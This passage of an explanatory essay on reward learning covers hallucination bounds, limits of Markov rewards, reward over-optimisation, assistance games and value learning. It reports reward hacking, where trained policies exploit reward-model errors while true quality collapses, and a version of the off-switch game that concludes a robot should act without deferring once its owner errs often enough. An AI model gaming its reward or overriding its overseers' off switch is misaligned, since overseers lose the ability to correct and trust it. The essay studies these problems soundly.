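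$$2e - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ measures miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and the total the training distribution gives them.

Suppose a model must state the birthdays of people it knows nothing about, and it gives all 365 dates the same probability. For each person there is one true statement and 364 false ones, so every statement falls just below the threshold. The judge rejects them all, so $\delta = 0$, and it is wrong on the half that are true, so $e = 1/2$. The bound is $1 - 1/364$, or 99.7%, which is almost exactly the model's error rate of 364/365.

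Kalai and Vempala had already linked calibration to false statements in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Their result implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one version of their bound becomes vacuous once the training text is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

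Kalai and colleagues point out that a model identical to an error-free training distribution would make no errors, but would need far too much data. When a model has to generalise from limited data, matching the training text conflicts with avoiding false statements. For example, a model that always writes "I don't know" avoids every false statement but matches the training text very poorly. Demonstrations from a knowledgeable expert can worsen this conflict, because they show confident answers to questions where the learner should admit ignorance.

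Switching to a reward solves the problem only if the reward is good. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right raises the expected score. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests changed so that they no longer penalize expressions of uncertainty. Their argument is therefore against using simple accuracy as the reward, as well as against matching distributions.

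### Tasks that no reward can express

A learner that infers a reward assumes that some reward describes the task. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no Markov reward can describe certain tasks. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state.

One counterexample requires an agent to take different actions in two states. For example, a robot in one of two rooms presses a red or a blue button, then moves to the other room whichever button it pressed. It may press red in the first room and blue in the second, or the reverse, but it must not press the same colour in both.

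Let $f$ be the total discounted reward the robot gets from its button in the first room, and $g$ the total from its button in the second. The two acceptable policies have values $f(\text{red}) + g(\text{blue})$ and $f(\text{blue}) + g(\text{red})$, and the two unacceptable ones have values $f(\text{red}) + g(\text{red})$ and $f(\text{blue}) + g(\text{blue})$. Both pairs have the same sum. If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, the acceptable pair would have the larger sum, which is impossible. So no Markov reward expresses this task.

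The robot could do the task if its state included the last button it pressed. A reward of 1 for switching colour would then be enough. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that Abel and others later resolved their counterexample by constructing a richer state.

Copying the experts doesn't avoid the problem either. Suppose half the demonstrations come from an expert who presses red and then blue, and half from one who presses blue and then red. A cloned policy that sees only the current room presses each button half the time in both rooms, so half the time it presses the same colour twice. Whether it learns a reward or a policy, the learner lacks a memory of which colour was pressed first.

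*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several rewards only if the ranking uses a weighted sum of those rewards. Suppose a bus company can give the north of a town 10 trips and the south none, the south 10 and the north none, or each 4. A planner who cares most about the worse-served district prefers the last timetable. But no weighted sum with positive weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ ranks it first, because it scores $4(w_1+w_2)$ and the better of the other two scores at least $5(w_1+w_2)$.

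Caution about risk is also hard to express as a reward. Someone might prefer 5 points for certain to a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble averages 5.5 points. Economists model this preference with a curved utility function, such as the square root of total points. For someone who starts with no points, the certain 5 give a utility of 2.24 and the gamble gives an expected utility of 1.66. Someone who already has 100 points should gamble, because the gamble then gives 10.27 and the certain points give 10.25. The right choice depends on the total so far, which a Markov reward can't take into account unless the state records it. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, two Markov rewards that rank all trajectories alike must give totals that differ only by scaling and an added constant. A designer therefore can't produce a curved utility by adjusting the rewards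 for individual steps.

They also consider instructions about what must remain possible, such as "always be able to return to the start". A designer can write a reward for any one environment that penalises states with no way back, but if a task really depends on the dynamics, no single reward works in all environments.

These limits matter less when a learner only has to match an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, because some reward makes that policy optimal. They matter when the reward also has to rank imperfect policies, which are usually the only ones a learner can find. If a task has one question and one answer, the reward can be any function of the whole answer, so it can easily include caution about risk.

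### Why a wrong reward gets worse with use

A reward that expresses the task well can still contain errors, and optimising it will push a learner towards those errors. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers.

| Answer | Starting probability | True quality | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
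| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward ranks the two common answers correctly, so it would look good in most tests. Its mistake is to put the rare third answer first. If we apply the formula for the penalised policy to these numbers, a smaller $\beta$ means harder optimisation:

| Penalty $\beta$ | Probability of third answer | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
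|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.03 | 7% | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

As the learned reward keeps rising, true quality improves at first and then collapses. By contrast, a slightly wrong copy of the starting policy that gives the third answer 4% of the time and the others 48% each has an average quality of 0.736, a loss of 0.007. A small copying error changes how often the policy gives each answer only slightly, whereas optimising the learned reward can turn a rare error into the only answer. An imitation error can still be serious if the rare answer is disastrous or if an early mistake leads to others.

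Not every error in a reward does this harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward that is too high by the same amount everywhere still ranks all answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring of several answers is safe. The harm depends on whether optimisation can find answers that the reward overrates relative to others.

Researchers call the decline over-optimisation, and it is common in practice. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that Gao and others found that the gap between a learned reward and a more reliable one grows predictably with the amount of optimisation. Direct preference optimisation can lead to a similar decline. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the decline also occurs when a model writes many answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. In the example above, the third answer is chosen 8%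 of the time with four attempts and 87% of the time with 100.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trained a reward model to predict the scores of a stronger expert model. In every training run, the policy began to over-optimise this reward model within 200 steps. Updating the reward model corrected the problem, but the policy soon over-optimised the new version too. A reward model that also learned from the expert's written comments was more resistant to over-optimisation.

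Training against a proxy reward can greatly reduce accuracy. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a legal reasoning model whose accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of training, while its proxy reward rose. In a larger comparison of the model before and after training, 141 of 320 answers went from right to wrong and four went from wrong to right. The trained model wrote longer answers with more citations and legal jargon.

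An overall score can also hide the problem. In *CriticHack* (2026), robots trained on rewards computed from images succeeded more often, but one kind of failure became more common.

This evidence comes mainly from preferences, scores and designed proxies, not from rewards inferred from demonstrations alone. There is little reason to expect inferred rewards to be safer, because correct demonstrations contain no examples of bad answers that should receive low rewards.

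### What should a machine that serves people learn?

Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning, now argues that giving a machine a fixed objective is a mistake, because people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly. The alternative is a machine that tries to satisfy human preferences but starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from human behaviour. In this setup, called an assistance game, the person can respond to the machine and teach it, which doesn't happen when a machine learns only from recordings.

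The off-switch game illustrates the advantage. Suppose a robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the owner always knows which case is true, letting the owner decide is worth 6 on average, so the robot has a reason to leave its off switch working.

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) restates the game for owners who sometimes choose wrongly. If this owner is wrong with probability $q$, deferring is worth $6 - 10q$, so the robot should act without asking once $q$ exceeds 40%. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, it should do so once $q$ exceeds 5%. Russell's argument therefore holds only if the robot is neither overconfident about the reward nor too pessimistic about the owner's judgement. The second condition again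 raises the problem of modelling human mistakes.

Uncertainty also helps only if the machine can still learn. If no more evidence will arrive, the machine does best by maximising the average of its candidate rewards, which is again a fixed objective. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects instead that Russell's machine is uncertain about which utility function a person has but assumes that the person has one.

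In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano distinguishes two kinds of value learning. An ambitious learner tries to find out what someone wants in the very long run, well enough to keep pursuing it after the person has died. A narrow learner finds out what the person is trying to do now, such as arranging a meeting for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. It may correct what the person would recognise as errors, but it doesn't replace the person's short-term goals with very different ones.

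Narrow learning looks more tractable, since it doesn't have to settle questions that people are unsure or inconsistent about. Christiano worries that it may not be enough once machines can make much better long-term plans than people can. The defence is that some narrow goals have far-reaching effects. People want to stay in control of their machines and to understand better what they want. A machine could help with both, and help people deliberate with fewer mistakes, without knowing their ultimate values.

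This defence is plausible, but it is still vulnerable to over-optimisation. A machine that tries hard to "keep my user in control" may find situations that score well under its concept of control but that the user would not call control. Christiano accepts that the machine needs a robust version of the concept, and expects it to keep asking people as circumstances change.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject preferences as the basic target. They argue that people construct preferences from values and reasons, so a reward that records only which option someone chose leaves out the reasons for the choice and may generalise badly to new options. They also argue that some values can't be put on one scale. For example, a person may be unable to rank a life of poverty in a democracy against a comfortable life without political freedom. If the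 two were equally good, adding a small payment to one would settle the choice, but it wouldn't. A single numerical reward has to treat them as equal or rank one higher.

They accept learned rewards for limited tasks, such as shopping, planning a trip or solving mathematics homework, where people readily trade one consideration against another. They doubt that such rewards will work across contexts. A general assistant that adds up rewards from different contexts would have an incentive to steer its user towards requests that are easy to satisfy. They propose that an assistant instead follow standards that suit its role and that the people affected by it have agreed on.

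The criticism applies most strongly to using a single reward to represent everything a person cares about. It applies less to rewards used in training, because developers still have to turn a role's standards into something a machine can learn. One way is to reward a medical assistant's answers by how well they meet the standards for that role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also see a use for generative models, since a model that imitates human text seems to learn roughly how people use words such as "helpful" and "fair". But they don't think such imitation is reliable enough without a more structured model of how people reason.

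### Between a reward and a copy

A learner can also use something in between, the expert's value function, and take the action with the highest value in each state. This does at least as well as the expert and sometimes better, without planning far ahead. But the value function depends on the goal, the dynamics and the expert's later behaviour, so it can become wrong when any of them changes. Learning it may also require more than recordings of the expert.

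Reward hedging protects against errors that the candidate rewards don't share. In the example with three answers, suppose the learner can't tell whether the learned reward or the true quality is the right score, so it judges each answer by the lower of the two. These lower scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.40, so it picks the first answer, which is the best. This protection may fail if the true quality isn't among the candidates. A learner that can ask questions could use disagreement among the candidates to decide when to ask.

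The most common compromise is to optimise a reward while staying close to a cloned policy. With $\beta = 0.03$, this gave the best result in the table, better than either copying or full optimisation. Choosing $\beta$ is difficult without knowing the true quality, and measuring that usually requires people to judge some of the new answers.

The penalty also limits how far the learner can surpass the expert. Suppose the cloned policy gives an ordinary answer almost every time and a brilliant one once in a million. With $\beta = 0.03$, the brilliant answer needs a reward about 0.41 higher to become as likely as the ordinary one. The penalty treats a rare answer that exploits an error in the reward the same way, so only a more accurate reward can suppress that answer without also suppressing the brilliant one.
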